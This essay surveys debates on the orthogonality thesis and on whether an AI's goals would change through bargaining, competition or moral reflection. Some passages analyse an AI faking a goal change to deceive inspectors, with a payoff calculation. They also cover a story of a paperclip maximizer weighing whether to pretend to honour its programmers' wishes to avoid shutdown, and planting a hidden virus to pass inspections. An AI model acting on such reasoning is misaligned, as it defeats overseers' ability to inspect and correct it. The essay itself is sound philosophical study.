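In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Tegmark (2014) imagines an AI with the goal of maximizing the number of people whose souls go to heaven. At first it encourages compassion and church attendance. Then it reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and discovers that souls do not exist, so its goal no longer refers to anything. Tegmark thinks the same could happen to any goal that people express in today's concepts, such as making human life as meaningful as possible.

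He then considers what a fully defined goal would look like. If everything is an arrangement of particles, and quantum effects are ignored, such a goal would specify how all the particles in the universe should be arranged at the end of time. But there may be no end of time, and an arrangement that the AI achieved earlier would not usually last. The AI could instead score every possible arrangement for goodness. There are more than a googolplex of these, a number with too many digits to write out. Most contain no stars, planets or people, so human preferences give little guidance on how to score them.

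Some goals seem definable in physical terms. Tegmark's examples include maximizing the computing capacity of the universe, the AI's ability to predict the future, or the fraction of matter in the form of a particular organism, such as humans or *E. coli* bacteria. He sees no reason to expect any definable goal to guarantee humanity's survival. He thinks humans are a historical accident and not the best solution to any well-defined physics problem, so an AI with a precise physical goal could probably achieve it more fully by eliminating them.

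Tegmark asks which goals are guaranteed to stay well defined, but an agent may not need that guarantee, because it only has to rank the options available to it. People value friendship without being able to define it in terms of particles, and a machine could use an equally rough rule. AIXI avoids the problem because its reward is a number it receives, whatever the world turns out to be made of. Tegmark's challenge therefore suggests at most that some goals are unstable when an agent's understanding changes, not that an intelligent agent could not have them.

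If Tegmark is right, the consequences are bad for humans. An AI devoted to meaningful human lives might not be able to keep its goal, while a paperclip maximizer probably could, because a paperclip is no harder to define physically than an *E. coli* bacterium.

Tegmark also worries that an AI might reject its goal once it understood where the goal came from. People who understand evolution still use contraception, and an AI might similarly find its programmers' goal banal and look for loopholes. But Tegmark explains that people feel loyal to their emotional preferences, not to the genetic goal behind them. An AI like that would keep whatever goals its training had given it, so the comparison is better evidence that programmers may fail to instil the right goal than that an AI will abandon the goal it has.

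Tegmark also observes that people often change their goals as they learn, and knows of no evidence that this stops above a certain level of intelligence. Häggström's 2021 paper suggests that people may do this because they are confused about what they want, a problem that a superintelligence with a clear view of its own goal would not have. Leaving aside the question of objective moral truths, he concludes that superintelligent agents would rarely or never change their final goals except in special strategic situations with other agents. Human behaviour fits both accounts, so it gives little reason to prefer either.

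### The cost of being able to pursue anything

*Orthogonality is expensive*, which the blogger Beren published in March 2023, describes a different limit, on an AI's ability to switch between goals. It starts with an AI made of three separate parts. A world model predicts the results of actions, a reward function ranks those results and a planner chooses the best plan. Developers could swap the reward function without changing the rest, as with Armstrong's replaceable utility function.

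Planning in this way at every step takes an enormous amount of computation. Many reinforcement learning systems therefore learn a policy, which maps situations directly to actions, or a value function, which estimates how much reward a situation will lead to. They do most of the computation during training, so choosing an action afterwards takes little. But a policy that works well for one reward may work very badly for another.

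A system that learns everything from a single reward may also lack the knowledge it would need for a different goal. For example, a warehouse robot rewarded only for fetching red boxes does not need to learn to tell blue from green. If its owners later want blue boxes, they will have to give it new experience as well as a new reward.

Beren connects this to the no-free-lunch theorem, roughly the result that no method can outperform all others on every possible problem. A system does well on some problems by exploiting patterns that are absent from others. Full generality is therefore one end of a range of trade-offs, and Beren places both humans and powerful neural networks somewhere short of it. Whether the future contains a few very general systems or many specialized ones would depend partly on how quickly the trade-offs worsen as systems become more general.

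None of this contradicts the orthogonality thesis, which is only the claim that for each goal, some system could pursue it. A specialized paperclip robot and a specialized nursing robot would both be examples, even if neither could do the other's job. The *LessWrong* version of *Orthogonality is expensive* separates "orthogonality in design", the possibility of building an AI for any goal, from "orthogonality at runtime", the ability of one AI to switch between goals, and its argument applies only to the second. After a reader complained that this distinction was hidden in a footnote, Beren moved it into the main text.

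The argument makes complete flexibility improbable in efficient systems, but it gives no reason to think that specializing in kindness takes fewer resources than specializing in paperclips. One commenter expects a chatbot to be easy to align with banter and hard to align with power-seeking, and expects the reverse for a game-playing agent. On that view, alignment could become harder as developers train more agents to plan over long periods. Another commenter suggests that large general-purpose models can pursue any goal a human might plausibly have, which is narrower than the full range of possible goals but still includes the goals of serial killers.

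Specialization could also make mistakes harder to correct. If a system's goal cannot be separated from its knowledge and habits, developers cannot make the system safe by replacing a single component. They would first have to notice that the goal was wrong, and then they may have to retrain much of the system.

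## Goals changed by bargaining and competition with other agents

The case for goal integrity leaves out how other agents will react. If they can see a paperclip maximizer's goal and would treat it better if it had a different one, changing its goal might lead to more paperclips than keeping it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* that an AI would benefit from rewriting its goal in a vast number of situations. Omohundro had already noted one, in which an agent gives itself a desire for revenge and shows it to an opponent to deter an attack.

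A machine that wants paperclips can have reason, by that very goal, to stop wanting them. If behaving differently were enough to produce more paperclips, it could change its behaviour and keep its goal. But Miller and colleagues describe a villain who has a scanner that reads goals, and who threatens to destroy everything the machine values unless it changes what it wants. No change in outward behaviour would satisfy him, so rewriting the goal is the best action available, judged by the old goal.

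They give three conditions that probably cover most such cases. The agent must expect to do better, by its present goal, if it changes that goal. It must care how other agents will treat it. And those agents must be able to observe its goal at least partly, since otherwise the change would not affect how they treat it. The first condition decides whether the agent changes its goal, but it usually holds only when the other two do.

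### A promise Alice can believe

The simplest example is a game between an AI and a person called Alice, who moves first and can play Nice or Mean. The AI wants her to play Nice and promises to reward her if she does. Miller and colleagues describe the game without numbers, but invented ones make it easier to follow.

| What happens | Alice gets | The AI gets |
|---|---|---|
| Alice plays Mean | 2 | 0 |
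| Alice plays Nice and the AI pays the reward | 3 | 7 |
| Alice plays Nice and the AI doesn't pay | 0 | 10 |

Once Alice has played Nice, the AI can give her the promised reward and finish with 7, or keep all 10. Its only goal is to maximize its score, so it will keep all 10. Alice can predict this, so she expects 0 from Nice and 2 from Mean. She therefore plays Mean, and the AI gets nothing.

Now suppose that the AI first changes its goal, in a way Alice can see, so that breaking a promise counts as a loss of 5. If she plays Nice, cheating is now worth 10 − 5 = 5 to the AI and keeping its promise is worth 7, so it will keep its promise. Alice expects 3 instead of 2 and plays Nice. Under the old goal, which doesn't penalize broken promises, this outcome is worth 7, compared with 0 if the AI had not changed. The AI therefore has reason to make the change even by the standard of its old goal.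 Any penalty greater than 3, the amount the AI gives up by providing the reward, would have the same effect.

Alice doesn't have to be certain that the change is real. If she thinks it is real with probability $q$, and that an AI faking it would never pay, she expects $3q$ from playing Nice, which is more than 2 whenever $q$ is above two thirds.

An AI could sometimes get the same result without changing its goal. If it could hand the reward to a trusted third party before Alice moved, she would play Nice and the AI's only goal would still be its score. People use contracts, deposits and courts to make their promises binding in this way. The pressure to rewrite goals should therefore be greatest where agents have no easier way to commit themselves.

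Reputation is another substitute, since an agent that expects many future deals may keep a promise to protect its reputation. Miller and colleagues think this works less well for an AI that can rewrite itself, because it could cheat Alice today and make itself visibly honest tomorrow, in time for its next partner. A bad reputation would harm it less, so others would have less reason to trust it to protect a good one. Declining to change would also look suspicious. They compare this to refusing to cast a spell that compels people to tell the truth. If everyone knew such a spell existed, someone who refused to cast it before a criminal trial would seem to have something to hide.

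### Threats and blackmail

The AI could threaten Alice instead of promising her anything. Suppose it can punish her for playing Mean, which lowers its own score by 1 and hers by 4. The threat fails for the same reason as the promise, since Alice knows that punishing her after she has played Mean would only waste the AI's resources. But if the AI visibly gives itself a strong enough desire for revenge, Alice can expect 2 − 4 = −2 from Mean and 0 from Nice. She plays Nice, and the AI scores 10 without punishing or rewarding her.

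With these numbers, a vengeful AI scores 10 by the old goal and an honest one scores 7. The difference arises because a successful threat never has to be carried out, while keeping a successful promise lowers the AI's score. Other numbers could reverse the order, and a real Alice might avoid a vengeful AI. Still, bargaining gives an agent a reason to acquire whichever motives influence others with the least loss to its existing goal, and those motives may be unkind.

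Complete honesty can also be a disadvantage. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is strong will leave it alone, one who knows it is weak will destroy it, and one who is unsure will only raid the surrounding fields. An AI that cannot lie will announce when its castle is strong, so its silence reveals a weak one, and it loses the castle half the time. If the AI can lie, the attacker doesn't believe its announcements and always raids the fields. Suppose the AI loses 2 points in a raid and 10 when the castle is destroyed. The AI that can lie loses 2 points every time, and the honest AI loses 5 on average. Honesty would be better if a raid took away 6 points.

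In a negotiation over how to split $100, an agent that would hate to receive less than $80 may well get $80, but two such agents would both leave with nothing. An AI might also make itself hate giving in to blackmail, so that blackmailers would not bother to threaten it. It would need to define blackmail carefully, because a café that refuses to hand over a latte until the customer pays $3.95 is also withholding something until it gets what it wants. Miller and colleagues conclude that nobody can say with much confidence which changes an AI would make to improve its bargaining position.

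They also describe a paperclip maximizer that expects to meet enemies later and visibly changes its goal so that green paperclips cause it enormous harm. Its enemies then make green paperclips to hurt it, which serves its original goal of maximizing paperclips.

### An ultimatum to the paperclip maximizer

Häggström uses an ultimatum to show how a paperclip maximizer could come to care about ecosystems, although no argument about their worth would persuade it. A more powerful AI, whose goal is to preserve ecosystems, captures the machine and can read its source code. The captor orders the machine to adopt the same goal. If the machine refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip the captor comes across. If the machine obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so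 the machine rewrites its goal.

The machine changed its goal for the sake of paperclips, though someone who saw only the result might mistake the change for a moral awakening. The new goal depends on who has the power to make the threat. A powerful paperclip maximizer could use the same kind of ultimatum to make an AI that cared about ecosystems abandon them.

The weak point in the story is the captor's promise. Once the machine has changed, neither AI wants paperclips for their own sake, and the material in the heap would be more useful to them for preserving ecosystems. The captor is then in the same position as the AI after Alice has played Nice. The machine should obey only if it has reason to think the captor will keep its word, such as being able to read the captor's code in return.

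The outcome also depends on the machine's decision theory, the rule by which it chooses among actions. According to Häggström, the ultimatum works on an agent that follows either classical theory. An agent following causal decision theory chooses the action with the best effects, while one following evidential decision theory chooses the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. But the ultimatum seems not to work on an agent that follows functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial proposal. Such an agent chooses the way of deciding that would have the best results, including those that arise because others can predict its decisions. If others can see that it never gives in to such ultimatums, they have little reason to issue one.

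The same reasoning could make goal changes unnecessary in the promise game. If Alice can predict how the AI makes decisions, an AI that reliably pays will get 7 and one that cheats will get 0. An AI using functional decision theory could see this and pay the reward while still caring only about its score. Miller and colleagues mention the dispute over decision theories but decide not to pursue it. The dispute affects the scope of their argument because some of the cases that seem to require a new goal may require only a better way of making decisions.

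### Real changes and pretended ones

An agent would usually gain most by falsely convincing others that it had changed. In the promise game, the AI earns 7 if it really changes and 10 if it fakes the change and Alice believes it. If she doesn't believe it, she plays Mean and the AI earns nothing. Faking is therefore the better choice if the chance of fooling her is above 70 per cent.

More intelligence may not always lead to more goal change. Miller and colleagues reason that a more intelligent AI would understand game theory better and so see more opportunities to gain by rewriting its goal. But it might also be better at deception. Their paper opens with a story in which a paperclip maximizer gives real weight to its programmers' wishes so that they will not turn it off. It considers merely pretending to do so, but decides that, at its current intelligence, the programmers would be too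 likely to catch it. A more intelligent machine facing the same programmers might have pretended. The effect of intelligence on goal change therefore seems to depend on how intelligent an agent is compared with those inspecting it.

Miller and colleagues suggest several ways others could observe an AI's goal. An AI could show its code, or rewrite the code to make its goal easier to read. A group of AIs could agree to run a program that inspected each of them and reported only their goals. Behaviour also reveals goals, since an agent that constantly acted against its goal to mislead others would greatly hinder that goal. An AI spread across light-years would find it especially hard to coordinate a deception.

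Inspection is easiest to imagine if an AI's goal is a separate piece of code. If the goal is spread through a neural network, even an honest AI might be unable to show others what it wants. It could then change its goal and gain nothing, because nobody would know.

A change of goal can also be real but temporary. Before rewriting its goal, an AI might hide a virus that later restores the old one, so that it passes every inspection in the meantime. After the change, it would not want the virus to work. The AI in the story therefore spends considerable computing power searching for a virus that its earlier self might have planted, and briefly considers destroying itself in case it has missed something. Other agents would also suspect a hidden virus, which makes even a sincere change less valuable.

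By the time the machine in the story is powerful enough to turn people into paperclips, it no longer wants to, because it cares equally about paperclips, its programmers and the flourishing of humanity. This suggests that a real change in an AI's goals could protect people even after they had lost all their bargaining power, whereas an alliance of convenience would not.

But the change has to happen while the AI still needs people. An AI that became dominant very quickly would never have had a reason to make the change. Miller and colleagues suggest that such an AI might still expect to meet its equals elsewhere in the universe, and might treat life on Earth well to signal its character to them. That would be a weak reason to rely on its good behaviour, since the AI might prefer to signal a trait other than mercy.

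Later bargains could also undo earlier ones. Suppose a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer form an alliance, and each agrees to care equally about both products. They then meet a powerful AI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree because, under their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The former paperclip maximizer now hates paperclips, even though each change to its goal looked worthwhile at the time.

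To prevent this, the machine could have added a clause to its goal at the first change, forbidding any later change that would be worse by its original goal. But the thumbtack maximizer would then have less reason to trust the machine, which would still ultimately care about paperclips. People bargaining with an AI would face the same problem if it promised to care about them but kept its original goal as the final test of any later change.

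### From a few rivals to thousands

Miller and colleagues' predictions depend on how much competition an AI faces. If it is by far the most powerful agent around, it has no reason to change its goal for the sake of others. If it has a few strong rivals, it will probably make some changes, and its intelligence will influence which ones. If it is one of many equals struggling to survive, it may give up almost all of its original goal.

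The last prediction requires that many AIs compete for limited resources they need to survive, any AI falling slightly behind its neighbours dies, all have access to the same technology, and they don't coordinate to reduce the competition. Suppose each AI gives a share $p$ of its concern to motives that make others treat it well, such as loyalty to allies, and the remaining $1 - p$ to its original goal. If every AI's share is 50 per cent and one raises its own to 51, it becomes the preferred ally and gains resources. The others have to match it or die, and then one of them raises its share to 52. With nothing to stop the process, $p$ approaches 100 per cent.

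The preprint said without qualification that an AI in such a world would abandon almost all of its goal. The published version adds "under certain plausible conditions" and treats convergence on a single goal as only a possibility. The AIs might agree to cap $p$, since all of them would then keep more of what they originally wanted. Each would be tempted to cheat, perhaps by making a change that only one useful neighbour could see. But AIs that can partly read one another's goals have some means of enforcing an agreement.

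Even competition without agreement might not produce a single goal. Suppose two AIs compete for a resource worth 4. An aggressive AI takes all of it from a passive one, two passive AIs share it equally, and two aggressive AIs fight and each lose 2. An aggressive AI does better than a passive one when all the others are passive, and worse when all the others are aggressive. With these invented payoffs, the two types do equally well when half the AIs are aggressive, so neither replaces the other.

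Bargaining might not erase an agent's original goals. A paperclip maximizer would probably accept a change to its goals only if it expected more paperclips as a result, so paperclips would keep some weight. Goals could also spread through coalitions, as when a paperclip maximizer gives some weight to thumbtacks and its partner gives some to paperclips. At the end of Miller and colleagues' story, nearly all the AIs ruling the universe care slightly about both paperclips and humans, because the original machine brought both concerns with it. Even this slight concern could matter because the AIs have immense resources. The outcome depends on the original machine having come to care about humans while its programmers could still turn it off.

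These cases count only against the version of the thesis that is meant to hold in every environment. Miller and colleagues also write that nothing in their analysis weakens the arguments that advanced AI is dangerous.

### Land's convergence on intelligence

Competition can change which goals are common even if no agent rewrites its own. Agents whose goals put them at a disadvantage may die out or lose their resources to others. The philosopher Nick Land thinks this kind of selection leads to minds that pursue greater intelligence for its own sake.

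Malcolm Pollack (2017), in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, quotes the central passage of Land's argument. Land claims that the instrumental goals Omohundro described, such as self-preservation, efficiency and creativity, "exhaust the domain of real purposes". He argues that every final goal in nature began as an instrumental one that creatures came to pursue for its own sake.

Pollack finds it plausible that evolution gave humans love and loyalty because these helped their ancestors pass on genes. But the conclusion doesn't follow. A parent who learns why love for children evolved still wants the children to be well, whether or not that spreads any genes. If final goals grew out of useful habits, the process has produced a great variety, including many that now do little for survival.

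Pollack replies that Land cannot know that there is no higher purpose outside nature. If there is one, Pollack says, people may be right to feel drawn to it, and if there isn't, he is free to choose any goal, such as loving his neighbour. The second point is close to the orthogonality thesis. To rule out such a choice, Land would have to show that minds with other goals lose to minds that seek intelligence.

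### The cost of a thin goal

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay published in April 2026, argues that goals that involve gaining intelligence and keeping options open have an advantage over "semantically thin" goals such as making paperclips. The claim covers agents that arise, persist, improve themselves and compete in complicated surroundings. The essay goes further than Jessica Taylor's obliqueness thesis, which holds that values and beliefs don't separate cleanly, by claiming that their entanglement pushes agents toward particular kinds of goals.

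The argument is that protecting a narrow goal takes thought that an agent could otherwise use to compete. Like its rivals, a paperclip maximizer has to learn enough physics, economics and strategy to win. It also has to keep its idea of a paperclip intact as its understanding of the world changes, and resist changes to itself that would make it more competitive but less devoted to paperclips. A rival that wants greater capability for its own sake can skip this extra work and put the effort into becoming more capable.

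A small handicap can matter if it compounds. If one AI grows by 10 per cent in each round and another by 9 per cent, the faster one is about two and a half times as large after 100 rounds and nearly 100 times as large after 500. But this assumes that the handicap grows with the agent. A stored definition of a paperclip takes a fixed amount of storage, which matters less as everything else expands. Guarding a goal might take resources in every round of self-improvement, but an AI devoted to intelligence would need similar resources to make sure that its successors were also devoted to intelligence and not to something easier.

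The standard reply is that a paperclip maximizer could pursue capability as a means to making paperclips. As long as serious competition lasts, it might behave exactly like an AI that valued intelligence for its own sake. Selection acts on what agents do, so it could not favor one over the other. The difference would appear when the maximizer turned from gaining capability to making paperclips, and a patient maximizer could delay that until its rivals were gone.

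The essay answers that selection also depends on whether an agent's motives hold up in situations it did not foresee. A machine that explores only when it can see how exploring would lead to paperclips may miss discoveries that a curious machine would make. In a comment on the *LessWrong* post *Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*, Taylor gives an example from the video game Minecraft. Rewarding an AI only for beating the game fails in practice, because the AI needs a long series of successes before it earns any reward. An AI rewarded for exploring and collecting resources is more likely to win, even though its rewards no longer match what its developers want.

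This is good evidence that an agent with limited foresight can benefit from valuing the means directly. The case for learned habits in *Orthogonality is expensive* also supports this. But a paperclip maximizer could have a habit of exploring too, and valuing the means can go badly wrong, as it did for the CoastRunners agent. The advantage of valuing the means also seems likely to shrink as agents get better at foreseeing the benefits of exploration, which is the opposite of what Land's view requires.

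The essay's evidence from human history is similarly mixed. It argues that general intelligence expanded evolution's crude drives, so that an urge to explore the next valley became a wish to map the background radiation of the universe. An alien looking at the Large Hadron Collider would not guess that its builders evolved to gather calories and find mates. But the essay's other examples include monasteries, animal welfare and people who ruin their lives over chess. These suggest that intelligence can take old drives in new directions that look very different from one another.

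### Winners and simple replicators

Selection works only while there are competitors. The essay accepts that its hardest objection is a single AI that wins early, stops everyone else from developing and keeps its thin goal. It replies that the winner would still need intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it could not fully predict. This seems true, but an AI can need intelligence without valuing it for its own sake. With no rivals to exploit its inefficiency, a paperclip maximizer could spend part of its resources on security and the rest on paperclips.

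The essay also argues that a mind reflective enough to conquer everything would probably notice that its goal was an accident of training. But it could notice this and not care, just as parents can know why love for children evolved and still love their own.

One commenter raises the opposite worry, that competition might favour agents with very little intelligence. Ants have been extremely successful because they fit their surroundings, even though evolution improves them slowly. Simple AI agents might do better than ants, since they could copy themselves using almost no resources and adopt useful tricks from one another. Huge numbers of fast, varied agents might then defeat a few brilliant ones. The author replies that ants are not competing to rule the universe, and that humans could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt.

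That reply shows that intelligence is enough to win some contests, but the essay's argument requires it to be enough in nearly all of them. The essay treats claws and shells as solutions to local problems and intelligence as a solution that works everywhere. But intelligence also uses energy and time, and in some environments its benefits don't make up for that. Selection produced the sea squirt, which digests part of its own brain, just as it produced humans.

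The essay lists findings that would count against its view. Increasingly capable models might keep their literal training targets through major changes in how they understand the world, or AIs that modify themselves might protect whatever goals they inherited, without drifting towards a general desire for more options. The author would also reconsider if agents with rigid, narrow targets regularly beat agents that sought intelligence, or if reflection tended not to unsettle narrow goals in humans or AIs. If an early winner locked in a thin goal, the view would be "much less comforting", even if selection worked as described over the long run.

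A contest between narrow agents and intelligence-seeking ones is probably the easiest of these to arrange, at least in a simulation. The result would be hard to interpret, because a narrow agent that sought intelligence as a means to its goal could look just like its opponent. In a fair test, the agents would have the same abilities and differ only in their final goals. The test would also have to run long enough for any disadvantage of keeping a narrow goal to build up, because a short contest would mostly measure how well each agent had learned the game.

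The results of such tests would bear mainly on the likelihood claim. They would not settle strong orthogonality in Yudkowsky's sense, because a goal that rivals tend to eliminate might create no special difficulty in a world without rivals. The supposed burden of guarding a thin goal is more relevant to strong orthogonality, because an agent might have to carry it even when alone. The essay does not estimate how large that burden is.

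If Land were right, the result would probably be worse for people than an ordinary alignment failure. Tarsney's version of the danger argument allows that a final goal such as human welfare could cancel an AI's tendency to seek power. The selection Land describes would favour agents that had lost any such goal and wanted resources and capability for themselves. According to the essay, its argument gives no assurance that such minds would be compatible with humans. Bargaining at least gives people a chance to make an AI care about them while it still needs their cooperation.

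## Whether moral knowledge would change a superintelligence's goals

Bargaining and competition change an AI's goals from outside. Some philosophers have suggested that goals could also change from within, because a mind that reasons well enough might discover that its goal is not worth pursuing. If so, a superintelligent paperclip maximizer would be unstable even without rivals, and these changes would favour good goals over bad ones. This exception to the thesis would therefore be very welcome to people worried about AI.

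### Two meanings of "intelligence"

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) reduce the argument that AI could wipe out humanity to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

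They take "intelligence" in the premise about control to mean general intelligence, the full range of human mental abilities at a higher level. In the orthogonality thesis, it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving whatever goal the agent already has. On this reading, an argument that combines the two fails because "intelligence" changes meaning between them.

Using the instrumental meaning throughout might repair the argument, but Müller and Cannon doubt it. Their example is AlphaGo, which already plays the board game Go at a superhuman level but threatens nobody because it considers nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a program would have to work out that it needs electricity, that people can switch it off and that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can think about things outside the game, such as its power supply, would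 not go on to ask whether winning at Go matters.

They compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order, while the general must keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. In another example, an adult playing chess with a small child lets the child win so that both enjoy the game.

These examples don't give Müller and Cannon enough support, because in each one a person drops a smaller goal for the sake of something they wanted all along. The general gives up the battle because she wants to win the war, and the adult loses on purpose because they already care about the child's enjoyment. A paperclip maximizer could be just as flexible, abandoning any plan or factory, or even its own survival, if that would lead to more paperclips. An agent could therefore be competent enough across many areas to be dangerous without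 being willing to give up its final goal. If so, both premises can use the same meaning of "intelligence", and the remaining question is what would happen if such an agent did examine its final goal.

### Four ways to keep a bad goal

Müller and Cannon consider four explanations of why a superintelligence might keep a bad goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, or it might be able to but never do so. It might reflect on its goals but never revise them, or revise them but still not act on the new ones. They object that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

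Häggström rejects two of these explanations. A superintelligence would be able to reflect, because by definition it can do any kind of thinking that humans can. It also could not revise its goals without acting on the new ones, because in AI research a system's goal is what it acts to achieve. If a machine said it now valued ecosystems but kept making paperclips, its goal would not have changed.

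Häggström leaves open how often a superintelligence would reflect on its final goal. It would think about its instrumental goals constantly, since choosing good ones is much of what intelligence is for. People seem to benefit from occasionally reflecting on their lives as a whole, and they do this more than other animals. Häggström calls it a wild extrapolation to guess from this that a superintelligence would do it even more, and he thinks how often it would do so may depend on its design.

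His main defence is goal integrity. A machine that judges every goal by how many paperclips would result would rarely find a reason to change its own, except where other agents reward or threaten it.

Dung suggests two explanations for why humans are different. The first is that people's final goals may really be basic drives, such as the needs for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is not very convincing, because hunger strikers are prepared to starve for a cause. The second is that training may fix an AI's final goals through a process separate from its reasoning, which may not be true of humans. This is more convincing, but it applies only to AI that developers build this way.

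Häggström told Patrik Lindenfors that a machine which switched to a worthier goal could never have been a pure paperclip maximizer. He concedes that this answer has "a bit of circularity to it", because it assumes that a final goal can survive moral insight, which is the point in dispute. The argument for goal integrity has the same problem. It assumes that the machine can judge goals only by its present one, but if moral truths could motivate a mind by themselves, the machine would have another standard.

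### What a Go player could think

Müller and Cannon think that people who fear AI draw an arbitrary line between the thoughts a vastly improved AlphaGo could have and those it could not. These people suppose that it could realize that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet they apparently suppose that it could not realize that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things are more important than winning at Go.

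The machine could easily have some of the thoughts they describe as inaccessible. If it planned to dominate the world, it would probably predict that doing so would involve suppressing others and might cause suffering. It could also accept that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, because contradictory goals would get in the way of winning. The hard cases are thoughts about what matters apart from Go.

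Häggström replies that calling a thought "accessible" to a superintelligence can mean that the machine could consider it or that the machine would come to believe it. A superintelligence could certainly consider any thought that a human can, but whether it would believe the thought depends on whether the thought is true. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, for example. He then considers the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. For an agent that values only its wins at Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins. If everything else is equal, including the number of wins, killing everyone has a utility of zero. The claim is false in the machine's terms, so a clever machine would reject it.

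This reply works only if the machine defines words such as "better" by its own goal. A machine that understood human language would know that people do not use such words to talk about its record at Go. Häggström therefore tries definitions unrelated to the machine's goal. On one, the claim means that killing everyone would break the Ten Commandments more often, and on another, that it would reduce the world's total of pleasure minus suffering. The machine could agree with both statements and still have no reason to care, just as a chess player has no reason to follow the rules of golf. To change the machine's behaviour, a moral claim would have to be true and also motivate whoever understood it.

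### From moral truth to moral action

Häggström and Dung both examine an argument that moral claims might do this. It has three premises:

1. Some moral claims are objectively true, whatever anyone thinks of them. This is moral realism.
2. A sufficiently intelligent agent would come to know these truths.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right thereby has a motive to do it, and this motive is strong enough to override their other desires. This is a demanding form of moral internalism.

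If all three are true, a superintelligence will act morally whatever goal it started with. Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it.

The argument fails if any one of its premises is false. If moral realism is false, the paperclip maximizer has no objective moral truth to discover, though it can still learn what humans value. If moral truths exist but intelligence cannot reveal them, the machine may never find out that its goal is wrong. If moral judgements do not motivate by themselves, it can know that killing is wrong just as it knows the capital of France, and still pursue the same goal.

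The moral motive must also be strong enough to outweigh the machine's other goals. Suppose the machine gives the wrongness of killing a person as much weight as the loss of 10 paperclips (the numbers are invented). If it can make 1,000 paperclips from the person's atoms, it will kill them despite its motive not to.

Many internalists would not accept such a demanding version. Dung describes a conditional form in which moral judgements motivate only people who are, for example, psychologically normal or practically rational, and a paperclip maximizer might be neither. Many internalists also accept that other desires can outweigh the moral motive.

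Müller and Cannon accept that a machine might have moral insight without moral motivation, but say that anyone who relies on this no longer needs the orthogonality thesis. That is true, but it does little to weaken the case for danger, which depends only on the part of the thesis that a superintelligence might not be motivated to act well. Tarsney's version uses only that part.

Even if all three premises are true, a machine that always does what is right might not spare humans. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome ethically, though it might not involve harming anyone. Häggström cites Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) that if the right act were always the one that produced the most pleasure, a superintelligence would have strong moral reasons to rearrange matter into whatever form experiences the most pleasure per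 kilogram per second. Human brains are far from that ideal, so it would replace them. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the machine converts the other hundred billion galaxies. But a machine that always did what is right could accept this compromise only if it were morally permissible.

Häggström also describes a middle position, which he credits to Stuart Armstrong. He pictures an AI's goal as a point that moves as the AI reflects. If the orthogonality thesis is right, the point could settle almost anywhere. If the three-part argument is right, it always settles on the morally correct goal. The middle position is that there may be a moderate number of places where it might settle, some much better for humans than others. Developers would then need to start the AI close enough to a good one.

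### What the survey figures show

The premises are fairly popular among experts. Dung cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, which included specialists in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true. Of these specialists, 65.35 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 41.18 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral internalism. Slightly more, 44.80 per cent, favoured externalism, the view that moral judgements do not motivate by themselves. The survey did not cover whether people can know moral truths, but Dung says that scepticism about this plays only a minor role in current debates.

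Multiplying 65.35 per cent by 41.18 per cent gives about 27 per cent, but this is not the probability that both views are true, because the share of experts who hold a view is not the chance that it is correct.

Also, 27 per cent would be the share of metaethicists who are both realists and internalists only if their opinions on the two questions were unrelated. The two percentages add up to 106.53, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 6.53 per cent must hold both views. At most 41.18 per cent could, if every internalist were also a realist. Dung thinks it clear that realists are more likely than others to be externalists, in which case the true figure is probably below 27 per cent.

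Even philosophers who hold both views may not accept the three-part argument, because the survey question covered internalism in general, and many internalists do not think that moral motives always override other desires.

Opinion on internalism is also divided and has changed over time. PhilPeople's *Moral motivation*, the survey's results page, shows that 41.01 per cent of all respondents favoured internalism, 39.33 per cent favoured externalism and 11.69 per cent were undecided. The page's comparison with the 2009 survey also counts unanswered questions. In that comparison, internalism fell from 34.91 to 29.63 per cent and externalism rose from 29.75 to 33.18 per cent.

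### Whether general reasoning would find moral truths

Some moral realists support the premise about knowledge by comparing ethics with mathematics. An AI able to take over the world would have to know calculus, and would surely know that no bachelor can be married. It could not learn such truths just by observing physical objects. They argue that if it can discover abstract truths by reasoning, it should be able to discover moral truths too.

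They add that being able to imagine something is poor evidence that it would happen. Nobody expects a machine far more intelligent than any human to deny evolution, even though it is easy to imagine a brilliant mind that does so while reasoning well about everything else. Perhaps nobody should expect such a machine to keep believing that paperclips are worth more than people, either.

Scott Aaronson raises a related objection to the usual story of the paperclip maximizer, in which it masters human moral philosophy to deceive people but never uses what it has learned to question its own goal. He accepts that this is possible but denies that it is trivial.

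The point about evolution is fair as a claim about what will probably happen. The comparison with mathematics is less convincing because, as Yudkowsky argued about sums, mathematical mistakes put a mind at a disadvantage, but an unusual preference need not. So even if there are moral truths, an intelligent agent might not face the same pressure to find them. One answer to Aaronson's puzzle is that an agent can understand a morality without being moved by it, just as a historian can master the theology of a dead religion without feeling a need to pray.

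Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could hold even if there are objective moral facts that every fully rational agent would understand, and even if understanding them is enough to motivate the agent. An agent might be flawless at means-ends reasoning but lack some other faculty that full rationality requires. He illustrates this with the example of a man who ignores pain on future Tuesdays.

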